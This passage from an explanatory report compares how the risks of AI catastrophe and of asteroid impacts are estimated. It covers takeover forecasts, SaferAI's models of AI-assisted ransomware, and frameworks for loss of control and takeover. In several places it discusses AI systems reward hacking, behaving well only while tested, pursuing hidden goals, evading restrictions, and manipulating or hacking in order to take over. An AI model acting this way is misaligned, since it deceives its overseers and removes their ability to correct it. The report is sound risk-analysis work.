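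| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | 3 years | AI companies fail to take proactive steps | Near 50% |

Christiano gave the one-year figure in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He said that the risk looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" and would be "significantly more" if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. The three-year figure appears in EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).

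A constant risk of 10% a year would come to 27% over three years. The higher figure could mean that Christiano expects the yearly risk to rise, but it also assumes that companies fail to act, so the two figures are hard to compare. Neither can be compared directly with Hubinger's. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano defining a takeover as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and people can no longer stop them. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover need not kill everyone.

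### The case against using these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic by pointing to past cases, a theory or a record of good judgment, and that none of these works for extinction from AI.

They accept that choosing past cases always involves intuition, even for car insurance. But they think AI differs much more from its supposed reference classes than any car accident differs from other car accidents. They think we can learn nothing from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

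Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that many serious risks, including nuclear escalation, have no clear reference class, but that forecasts of them can still be useful. In December 2021 the site's users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. By February 11, 2022, they had raised it to 70%, while some commentators still insisted there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on February 24. This example counters the general objection to forecasting unusual events, but it is less helpful for AI extinction, because countries have invaded their neighbors many times and the forecasters could update on satellite images of troops.

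Narayanan and Kapoor use a Sherlock Holmes story to show how a theory can justify a probability. Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect on a particular night at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out what the man is looking for and how he is searching. Asteroid specialists have a similar understanding of orbits. AI forecasters have tried to build theories, for instance by assuming that AGI would need about as much computation as a human brain. Such assumptions are far weaker than the theory of orbits, and they do not address loss of control.

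One of their readers suggested building a model anyway, stating every assumption as a range of probabilities and testing which of them affects the result most. Such a test identified the most important assumption behind the asteroid curve of global effects, but it cannot determine an assumption's true value.

The remaining way to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe is judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" and point out that they vary enormously even among people who have debated each other for months. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at about 0.1% or less. The forecasters' written explanations contained no quantitative models of what would happen once powerful AI existed. In one scenario, AI cooled the planet because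 computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wiped out humanity.

Hickman answered that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", and they expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk. Both positions involve some view of how likely things are. Several of their readers objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that slowing AI down would make it worse. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom, which is a principle about government, not a claim about probability.

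Numbers also allow others to catch contradictions. Hickman imagined someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers cannot all be right, because a 1% chance of the attack times a one-in-a-thousand risk after it is one in 100,000, ten times the person's total. Others can find this mistake without waiting for a catastrophe, which they could not do if the person had said only "very unlikely".

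### How many forecasts would expose an error

Contradictions in a forecaster's estimates are easier to find than a consistent bias. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case G gives 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of scoring higher. They conclude that nobody could ever detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates small risks.

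The calculation uses the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Call G's minimum ε, so that ε = 0.01. On a question with p below ε, F's expected lead is

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − ε)]

On every other question the lead is zero. Averaged over all questions, it comes to about ε²/4, or 0.000025 per question.

Luck easily hides so small a lead. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that F and G answer different questions, so one of them may simply get easier ones. The variance of a single score is 1/4, and the variance of the difference between two independent scores is 1/2. For a 95% chance of finishing ahead, F's expected lead must be 1.645 times the standard error, which requires

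N = 1.645² × (1/2) ÷ (ε²/4)² ≈ 2 billion

Narayanan and Kapoor's figure of one hundred million is 1/ε⁴, which leaves out the constants. Under their own assumptions, including the constants makes the figure about twenty times larger.

But a tournament can give everyone the same questions. F and G then get identical scores whenever p is at least 1%, and the luck of easy or hard questions disappears. The variance of the difference falls to about ε²/4, the same as the average lead, so

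N = 1.645² ÷ (ε²/4) ≈ 108,000

The estimate of 108,000 questions is very rough, because only about 1,080 of them would have a true probability below 1%, and only about five of those events would happen. With the Brier score, another common measure, the drop is even greater, from Narayanan and Kapoor's trillion forecasts to about 80,000. Even so, 108,000 questions would fill more than 600 tournaments the size of the one in 2022.

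An organizer could do better by asking only about rare events. If all the true probabilities were below 1%, about 1,100 questions would be enough. Gross exaggeration would be even easier to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if the forecaster were right, the chance of that would be only 5%. So exaggeration of small risks is detectable in principle, but the organizer would need hundreds of independent rare events that resolve soon. The events would also have to resemble AI extinction closely enough for forecasting skill to carry over, which brings back the reference class problem.

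Scoring rules may encourage forecasters to exaggerate small risks. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that someone with only a vague idea of a small risk does best to report the higher end of the range they find plausible.

Astronomers could not validate their impact probabilities with this kind of track record either. Farnocchia estimates that an asteroid the size of 2024 YR4 reaches a 1% chance of impact about once in 50 years, so 300 such forecasts would take about 15,000 years. People trust the probabilities because the same calculations also predict where the asteroid will appear in the sky, and astronomers can check those predictions within days, as they did for 2024 YR4. No theory of AI links a prediction that researchers can check soon to the probability of a catastrophe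 decades later.

Some researchers are looking for looser links between test results and forecasts. In a pilot survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and METR, which measures what AI systems can do, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters said how particular test results would change their expectations of AI progress (METR, 2025). Their answers at least commit them in advance to what would count as evidence.

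### What happens if nobody acts

Astronomers normally calculate an asteroid's impact probability by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. A reader of AI as Normal Technology explained why this is right. If a large asteroid were on course for Earth and engineers were certain to divert it, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but a government that canceled the mission for that reason would bring the danger back. The useful number is the risk without the mission, because governments need it to judge the mission's value.

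Forecasters can estimate the probability of an asteroid impact assuming nobody acts to prevent it, but they can't do the same for AI catastrophe, because without human action there would be no AI. They might instead imagine AI becoming more capable while nobody works on safety. One reader considered this unrealistic, since companies want products that do what customers ask. Another doubted that this incentive is enough, because a farmer also has an interest in keeping animals alive but may not treat them well. If that is right, a forecaster has to decide how much safety work to count as normal business, and different choices will give different probabilities.

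Estimates change with the response they assume. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who rated 24 kinds of AI risk. Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, with "catastrophic" defined broadly enough to include losses of more than $100 billion. The number fell to five if people took pragmatic measures against the risks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says more generally that estimates may disagree because they assume different safeguards and institutions.

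Many published estimates don't state what they assume about government intervention. Hubinger gives extinction more than a 10% chance within a decade, which presumably includes some chance that governments step in. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel saw a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some panelists also expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. A frightening forecast could also lead to such laws, and if no catastrophe followed, nobody could tell whether the forecast had been wrong or the laws had prevented the catastrophe.

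Probabilities can still be useful for AI, although the first reader concluded that all this makes them "entirely useless". A government choosing between two policies needs to know the risk under each, not the risk in a world where nobody acts, and forecasters can estimate each risk separately. These estimates would still be judgments, and forecasters would have to take care that only the policy differed. The panel's slow and rapid scenarios do not meet this standard, because a world in which AI advances quickly may also have more investment, fiercer competition and weaker regulation.

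### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 adds

AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected in 2022, and Christiano based his November 2026 warnings partly on this progress. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that, over nine months, experts more generally had also come to expect a larger impact from AI.

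Forecasters can also be scored on this kind of question. Epoch AI, a research group, checked a survey's predictions for 2025 and found the median prediction mostly accurate on five tests related to AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of such milestones but caution that test scores are weak evidence of real-world effects.

Progress of this kind bears mainly on Carlsmith's first two premises, that people will be able to build very capable AI and will want to. If both were certain, the 2021 estimate would rise from 5% to 10%. Mathematical results are not direct evidence on the remaining premises, which concern whether people can keep such systems under control. Speed may still matter for control indirectly, since both optimists and pessimists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt.

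Misbehavior in tests is more relevant to whether people can control AI. Models sometimes find a "reward hack", a way to get a high score without doing the task as intended. Christiano told Patel that fixing these hacks and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Hubinger similarly says in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* that the danger does not come from present models, but that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

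How much such behavior should raise an estimate depends on how much more likely it is if powerful AI will be hard to control than if it will be easy. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that systems that do not seek power would be much harder to build than systems that do. If the misbehavior seen so far is twice as likely when that is true, the 40% becomes 57%, and the overall estimate rises from 5% to 7%. If the misbehavior is equally likely either way, because early versions of any technology have faults that engineers later fix, the estimate should not change. Good behavior is ambiguous too, since a sufficiently capable model might recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts. Researchers can count how often a model cheats, but they have no superintelligent systems, safe or unsafe, to compare it with.

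## How the consequences of AI failure or misuse are modelled

To estimate the risk from an AI system, an analyst has to test what it can do, then estimate who would use that ability, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. PAIR covers the corresponding steps for asteroids. No model covers AI as broadly, but researchers have built detailed models of some kinds of misuse, especially cybercrime, where police records and company surveys provide some initial data. They have no such records for loss of control, and most studies of it don't model what happens after people lose control.

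Most research on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, finds that scenarios have become more sophisticated but researchers have few ways to assign probabilities to them or compare their importance. Engineers can assess a nuclear plant or an aircraft because they can list the main ways it could fail. Nobody has such a list for an AI system that people use for many purposes in many settings, and its errors may go unnoticed because the output looks right.

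### A ransomware estimate, factor by factor

Some of the most detailed models of AI misuse come from SaferAI, a research organization. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, cover nine kinds of cyberattack, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. For each they calculate

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success

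They begin with a baseline in which AI gives attackers no significant help. The only baseline they set out in full covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. In it, a group of about ten criminals enters a company's network through a software flaw, copies its files and encrypts the originals. The group then demands money to unlock the files and keep the copies private.

| Factor | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
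|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom per successful attack, counting victims who do not pay | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Victim's recovery costs | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The chance that an attempt succeeds is 6.4%, and the two kinds of cost add up to about $0.8 million, so the expected harm is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

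Each factor depends on further assumptions. To estimate the number of groups, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware supplied by larger operations. They assumed that 200 of these are groups of the right size, that 40% of those attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both copy and encrypt files, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws. That leaves about nine groups, which they rounded to ten.

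They had three estimates of the number of attempts per year: 150 based on the hours a group could work, 350 based on the number of known successes, and 400 based on the income a group would need to stay motivated. They chose 200 because they gave the most weight to the first estimate.

The 6.4% is the product of the probabilities of eleven steps, all of which must succeed. For instance, the attackers have a 90% chance of collecting valuable files and an 80% chance of encrypting enough of them to disrupt the business. Carlsmith used the same method for AI catastrophe, but criminals have carried out the steps in this attack many times.

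Murray and colleagues could also compare part of their result with real data. Their baseline implies about $21 million a year in ransoms for these ten groups. Scaling this up to the roughly 3,000 people they think work as affiliates gives about $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in ransoms worldwide in 2024. The comparison is loose because the figure of 3,000 people is an assumption, but analysts of AI catastrophe have no worldwide total to compare their estimates with.

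### How AI enters the model

The next step is to estimate how each factor changes when attackers use AI. No data connect an AI system's test scores with real criminals' success, so Murray and colleagues used expert elicitation. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part.

The experts considered AI systems that could solve increasingly hard tasks from two benchmarks, or standard tests. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. Each expert had 50 estimates to make, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and revised them.

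The benchmarks are a poor guide to some factors. Neither tests negotiation, but the model estimates AI's effect on ransom negotiations from its performance on Cybench, partly because some of the puzzles involve cryptography. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert gave a figure only a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

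Getting estimates from human experts can take months, so Murray and colleagues did this only for the ransomware scenario. For the others, they had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five specialists, such as a malware analyst. When they tested the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario, the probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but the estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected AI to increase total harm far more than the simulated ones did, in some cases by over ten times as much.

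The published figures for ransomware with AI come from the simulated experts. They summarize 100,000 random draws from the ranges those experts gave:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most common result | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Systems that reliably solve every task in both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

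The most common result is roughly twice as high for the second kind of AI as for the first. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty for the October 2025 systems, where the high figure is about 200 times the low one, even though the estimate covers only a single, familiar type of crime.

The $102 million baseline and the $103 million here were calculated differently, so their closeness does not show that AI made no difference. The baseline multiplies best guesses, while the second figure is the peak of a lopsided distribution, and the two methods can give very different results. Multiplying the most likely probabilities for the steps of an AI-assisted attack gives a chance of success of about 11%, or just under 4% if success includes getting the victim to pay. The most common value in the simulations was 1.6%.

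Lopsided distributions may also have distorted the comparison between scenarios. The AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, but reduced it in state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. According to the simulated experts, AI tools could hinder skilled attackers. But their estimates also had narrower ranges than the baseline, leaving out some of the rare, very costly attacks that raise an average, so the expected harm can fall even if the typical attack is just as damaging.

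All four factors in the cyber models contribute about equally to the uncertainty, whereas PAIR's curve for global effects has a single weak point, its onset. Better data on only one of the four factors would therefore still leave a wide range. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers and published them mainly so that others could see where they disagree.

### Why models of crime stop short of catastrophe

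This method is hard to extend to a catastrophe by entering larger numbers, because Murray and colleagues favored scenarios involving attacks that have often happened before. They point out that if nobody currently carries out a type of attack, the baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are zero. Multiplying zero by any increase gives zero, so an analyst would have to make up the starting numbers.

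Another difficulty is that the harm can depend on how a government responds. In the most destructive of the nine scenarios, a state's hackers gain the ability to shut down a large part of the American power grid during a crisis. By assumption, they aim to cause billions of dollars in losses without doing so much damage that the United States would clearly retaliate. If they misjudge that limit, the result might be a war that matters more than the blackout itself. Asteroid models have a similar gap when they leave out the possibility that a government mistakes an airburst for an attack.

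All nine models measure harm in dollars, although Murray and colleagues accept that attacks on critical infrastructure could kill people. They also doubt that experts can account for extreme outcomes when asked for an average and a range, and suggest modelling these outcomes separately.

The models assume that defenders don't improve their security in response to AI, because attackers will probably adopt it faster. They also assume that attackers can get around any safeguards built into the AI. The first assumption could make the estimates too high if defenders catch up. The models also need regular updates because criminals change their methods. The ransomware group Cl0p, for example, used to both encrypt and steal its victims' files, but now increasingly just steals them.

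For biological weapons, the evidence is even thinner. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to use expected harm to set common safety limits for AI companies. They produced illustrative numbers for cyberattacks but concluded that the evidence on biological weapons could not support an estimate. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years at least sets an upper limit on their frequency. Baum's formula for failures that have never happened uses the same reasoning and has the same weakness. The years without attacks were mostly years without capable AI, so the limit may not hold in future.

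### The missing scale of severity

Researchers can also give up on precise numbers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI (2025)* adapts the methods of nuclear and aerospace engineers. It traces paths from an AI system's abilities to harm in society and rates each path in broad bands. Murray and colleagues summarize its formula for likelihood as

P(harmful scenario) = P(ability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

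The bands for likelihood and severity span orders of magnitude, and the severity levels run from marginal to globally catastrophic. Such bands avoid false precision but can hide large differences. For example, if one band ran from 100 million to a billion deaths, a policy that saved 800 million lives might not change the rating.

The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* likewise rated severity on a scale with a written description of each level. The descriptions cover physical harm, damaged infrastructure, financial losses and intangible harms, such as harm to democracy. Such a scale can cover many kinds of AI risk, but the experts have to judge how a weakened democracy compares with a destroyed power station.

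Asteroid specialists can at least compare any two objects by impact energy and estimate the energy at which global effects begin. AI has no equivalent measure. The computing power used to train a system is measurable, but it doesn't determine who will use the system or what for.

Insurers treat catastrophic losses in two parts, how often events happen and how much each one costs. *Dark Speculation* (2025) applies their simplest model to AI. The total loss up to time t is

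L(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of events up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one event. If losses do not depend on how often events occur, the expected total loss is the expected number of events times the average loss. Assuming this independence is reasonable for asteroids but doubtful for AI, because an improvement that makes attacks easier could also make each one more damaging. If the number of attacks and the average damage both tripled, the expected total loss would be nine times as high.

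### Greater ability, uncertain harm

AI companies mostly base their safety rules on what a system can do, because they can test that. Anterola and colleagues compare the cyberattack thresholds of two companies. The "High" level in OpenAI's April 2025 framework depends on abilities such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold depends on whether the system adds expected harm on a severe scale. The same AI system could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

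Ability and harm can even move in opposite directions. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%. Yet the average ransom payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025, according to a survey by the security company Sophos that Murray and colleagues cite. This doesn't show that AI reduces crime, because companies had also become more reluctant to pay and police had disrupted LockBit, once the most active ransomware group. But a forecast of ransom sizes based on the benchmark alone would have been wrong.

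The number of software flaws discovered does not show how many will be exploited. If AI doubles the number of flaws that people find and criminals exploit the same share as before, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. If companies also repair flaws faster and the exploited share halves, the number of exploited flaws stays the same.

Even the total harm from cybercrime is poorly known. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate from early 2026 of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI's total for 2024 was $16.6 billion, but that counts only losses that victims reported, while the larger figure covers the whole world and includes spending on security.

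A yearly total of $500 billion is 500 times the $1 billion in damage that California's law counts as catastrophic, but that threshold applies to a single incident. The FBI's figure came from 859,532 complaints, which averaged about $19,000 each. Cybercrime can therefore have a very high expected loss without any single incident being catastrophic.

Anterola and colleagues also account for how a company releases a system. They multiply the expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a system the public can use through the company's own servers and lower if only approved customers have access. The factor can be higher than 1 if the company publishes the system's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone can then copy the system and remove its safeguards. They regard the evidence for these factors as the weakest in their model, so the same test results could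 lead to very different estimates of harm.

### What happens after people lose control

Researchers have no real cases of catastrophic loss of control to study, and they could not safely observe one. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) therefore proposes a score for predicting it and tests the score on simulated failures. In the simulations, AI systems could pursue hidden goals, undermine rival systems, work together to get around restrictions or develop their abilities beyond what people had authorized. A successful test would show that the score predicts bad behavior in a controlled setting, but not how much harm the same behavior would do outside it.

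Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, separates the takeover from the catastrophe that might follow:

R = P_T × P_K

P_T, the probability that AI systems become able to take over the world, depends on six abilities: improving their own intelligence, planning, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and doing economically valuable work. P_K, the probability that the systems then take over with catastrophic results, depends on whether they have dangerous goals.

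The six abilities are related, so the chance of a system having all of them isn't simply the product of their probabilities. For example, a system that manipulates people well can trick them into revealing passwords, which helps it hack. Suppose each ability has a 50% chance of reaching the level needed for a takeover. The chance of having all six would be 1.6% if the abilities were independent and 50% if they always developed together. Baum doesn't specify a formula for combining them and presents the model as too incomplete to produce a full estimate.

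In 2024 Baum judged that language models fell well short of what a takeover would probably require, mainly because they were poor at planning. AI systems have since become much better at planning, so that judgment is out of date.

The formula also leaves out the size of the harm. R is the probability of a catastrophe, which Baum defines to include extinction, a large fall in population or much worse living conditions around the world. These outcomes could differ by billions of deaths. Baum concentrates on the takeover because a system's plans for the world matter only if it can take control. PAIR does estimate the number of people affected, but its estimate for global effects comes from an assumed curve.

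*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) goes a little further by sorting examples by severity and duration. Duration matters because people might quickly shut down a system that caused great damage, while a less destructive system might stay beyond their control for years. An estimate based only on immediate deaths would make the second case look less serious, even if people never regained control.

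A 2025 RAND report worked backwards from the most extreme outcome, human extinction, to examine how AI might cause it. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the researchers found that extinction was possible but extremely difficult to cause. They considered nuclear war and climate change unlikely routes and pandemics a greater threat. RAND scientist Michael Vermeer explains the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* and regards pandemics and nuclear war as more tangible concerns than "AI doom".

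Extinction is a very high threshold, since a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people. Little can therefore be inferred from RAND's conclusion about the chance of a catastrophe that kills a quarter of humanity, the threshold Morrison and colleagues used for asteroids. A nuclear war could easily kill more than a quarter of humanity without causing extinction.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that the order of events matters. If an AI system first gained control over people, it could order some of them to kill others or to build weapons under a false pretext. It would also have unlimited time, so it wouldn't need a single weapon that could reach everyone. The objection is reasonable if the loss of control is complete and permanent, but it assumes that the AI has already gained control, which is the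 hardest step. RAND's researchers and their critics could agree on how deadly every weapon is and still disagree about extinction, because they make different assumptions about whether people could still resist.

### Harm without a clear event

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without an attack or a takeover. As AI systems take on more work and decisions, societies might depend less on human participation. Institutions could then slowly stop serving human interests, even if no AI system was hostile and no single technical advance transformed the world.

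An analyst would struggle to enter a gradual loss of influence in any of the formulas above. The insurers' model adds up losses from separate events, so if there are no events, the total is zero. In the disaster formula P × ψ × V(S), everyone would be exposed, but there would be no blast or heat whose severity determines how many die, and perhaps nobody would die as a direct result. Kaplan and Garrick's table of scenarios could still include it, but analysts would need to measure the consequence in something other than deaths or dollars.

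SaferAI's method does not solve this problem. Murray and colleagues hope to extend it to biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but they do not claim it applies to diffuse risks whose effects build up over time, such as disruption of the labor market.

The evidence for gradual disempowerment is also disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. In one version, AI gradually weakens economic and political systems, making them more likely to collapse. The harm might then appear only after another shock, such as a financial crisis or a war, and an analyst would have to decide how much of the harm to attribute to AI.

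A slow process gives people more time to notice and respond, but whether they would depends partly on whether the institutions responsible for responding still have the ability and motive to act. An asteroid model can treat the strength of institutions before the impact as given, but here their decline is the harm that analysts want to measure.

### Which gaps are shared

RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a 2024 study for the US government, covers six threats, including AI and asteroid and comet impacts. For each, it considers what causes the risk, how uncertain it is and whether it is likely to change in the next decade. Asteroid and comet impacts begin with one kind of event, a collision, while the chapter on AI divides the consequences into nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage, the disruption of society and its infrastructure, and the disempowerment of humanity.

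Nuclear war and pandemics are also among RAND's six threats. Part of the AI estimate therefore depends on how well researchers understand these other dangers, and adding the six risks together could count the same war twice. The table compares the gaps at each step for asteroids and AI:

| Step | Asteroid impact | AI catastrophe | Type of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often it begins | Astronomers count asteroids, craters and fireballs | Analysts have partial records of crime and none of a takeover | Mostly AI's own |
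| Severity of the event | Specialists use impact energy | Analysts have no common physical measure | AI's own |
| Changes in the danger | The rate of impacts stays nearly constant | AI's abilities change every year | AI's own |
| Response to defenses | The asteroid does not react | Criminals adapt, and an AI system might too | AI's own |
| Direct harm | Models combine blast data with population maps | Surveys give costs for common crimes only | Partly shared |
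| Further failures | PAIR leaves out cascading hazards | Cyber models cover few effects beyond the target | Shared |
| Threshold for global catastrophe | The onset of global effects is an assumption | Researchers have not agreed on a threshold | Shared |
| Social response | Governments might share food, hoard it or fight | Governments might cooperate, shut systems down or retaliate | Shared |
| Recovery | Survivors may or may not rebuild | People may also have to regain control | Shared in part |
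| A clear event to count | The impact has a time and place | A gradual loss of influence may have neither | AI's own |

Asteroid and AI risk models have the most similar gaps when AI leads to a familiar kind of disaster. If an AI-assisted attack caused a nuclear war and the smoke ruined harvests, analysts would need to estimate how many people would die from food shortages, as they do for a large asteroid impact. Better models of food storage and trade would improve both estimates.

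The comparison fails when an AI system resists people's efforts to respond. After an asteroid hits, survivors have to deal with the damage, but not with an opponent that anticipates their plans. Evidence about how people recover from earthquakes and famines may therefore be of little use for estimating recovery from an AI takeover.

A good measurement of an asteroid's diameter remains useful until the asteroid hits, but Murray and colleagues warn that cybercrime data more than a year old may no longer describe the current situation. Their model lets analysts enter new benchmark results, but the experts' judgments about what those results mean for crime may also go out of date.

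Asteroid risk assessment doesn't help in modelling gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over their institutions. The people affected might disagree even about whether it had happened, whereas specialists who disagree about how many people an asteroid impact would kill would still agree on whether one had occurred.

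## How the least-known link affects the total estimate

A total risk estimate is the product of several quantities, some much less certain than others. Multiplication determines how much each quantity's uncertainty affects the total.

### How errors combine

Suppose an analyst's estimate of how often large asteroids hit Earth could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction. Published estimates do differ by about that much. For objects over 140 meters wide, Nugent and colleagues calculated 91 impacts per million years, while *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of the near-Earth asteroid population, gives 42 to 52. Suppose also that the estimate of deaths per impact could be wrong by a factor of 30. Both are 90% ranges, so the analyst is 90% sure that the true number of deaths per impact is between a thirtieth of the estimate and 30 times it.

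On a logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition. If the two errors are independent and follow bell curves on that scale, their spreads add in quadrature, which means that one squares them, adds the squares and takes the square root:

ln k = √[(ln 2)² + (ln 30)²] = √(0.69² + 3.40²) = 3.47

k is the uncertainty factor for the total, and e^3.47 is about 32. The total is therefore hardly less certain than the death toll alone. Perfect knowledge of the impact rate would reduce the factor from 32 to 30. Narrowing the death toll from a factor of 30 to a factor of 10 would reduce it to 11, even with no better data on impacts.

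Assuming that the errors are independent is reasonable for asteroids, because a mistake in counting them has nothing to do with how well countries share food. The assumption is more doubtful for AI, because an analyst who overestimates how capable future systems will be may overestimate both the chance of a catastrophe and the damage. If two errors always go in the same direction, their factors multiply, so factors of 2 and 30 give a combined factor of 60.

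### Moving the asteroid threshold

The global catastrophe threshold is a good test because astronomers know the rate of large impacts unusually well. *NEOMOD 3* calculates asteroids' sizes by combining a survey of their brightness with infrared measurements of how reflective they are. It estimates that asteroids over 1 kilometer wide hit Earth 1.51 to 1.74 times per million years, a range of only about 15%. The model's size distribution implies about one-thirteenth as many impacts by asteroids over 3 kilometers wide, if each object has the same chance of hitting Earth.

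Assume that every impact above the threshold kills two billion people, about a quarter of humanity, and ignore deaths from smaller ones. The expected number of deaths per year is then two billion times the yearly rate of impacts above the threshold:

| Threshold | Impacts per million years | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 1.6 | 3,200 |
| 1.5 km | 0.72 | 1,400 |
| 2 km | 0.34 | 700 |
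| 3 km | 0.12 | 240 |

Moving the threshold from 1 to 3 kilometers divides the estimate by about 13. Across the full range of impact rates in *NEOMOD 3*, the first row varies only from 3,000 to 3,500 deaths. The assumed death toll matters nearly as much as the threshold. The first row would be 1,300 deaths if an impact killed a tenth of humanity and 13,000 if it killed everyone.

These figures are long-run averages that ignore what surveys have found. If astronomers have found 90% of the asteroids over 1 kilometer wide, and none of the ones they have found will hit in the next century, a 1-kilometer threshold leaves about 320 expected deaths a year. A 3-kilometer threshold leaves none, because astronomers have already found all the near-Earth asteroids of that size, as Boslough noted in 2010.

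### Four answers from one survey on AI

A wide spread also makes it harder to choose a single number for an estimate. If 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally plausible values for a risk, the median (the middle value) is 1%, and so is the geometric mean (the cube root of their product). The arithmetic mean (their sum divided by three) is 3.7%, because the highest value contributes nearly all of the sum. The gap between the arithmetic mean and the median widens as uncertainty grows. In the asteroid example with a factor of 32, the arithmetic mean is about nine times the median.

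In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates applied this kind of analysis to a chain of steps based on Carlsmith's premises. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. Respondents assumed that someone invents AGI and gave a probability for each of six steps leading to a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control. In each of 5,000 simulations, Bates picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers.

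About 51% of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave a risk of at least 50%. When probabilities are multiplied together, a single answer of 10% divides the product by ten, and later answers can't raise it again because even a probability of 100% leaves it unchanged.

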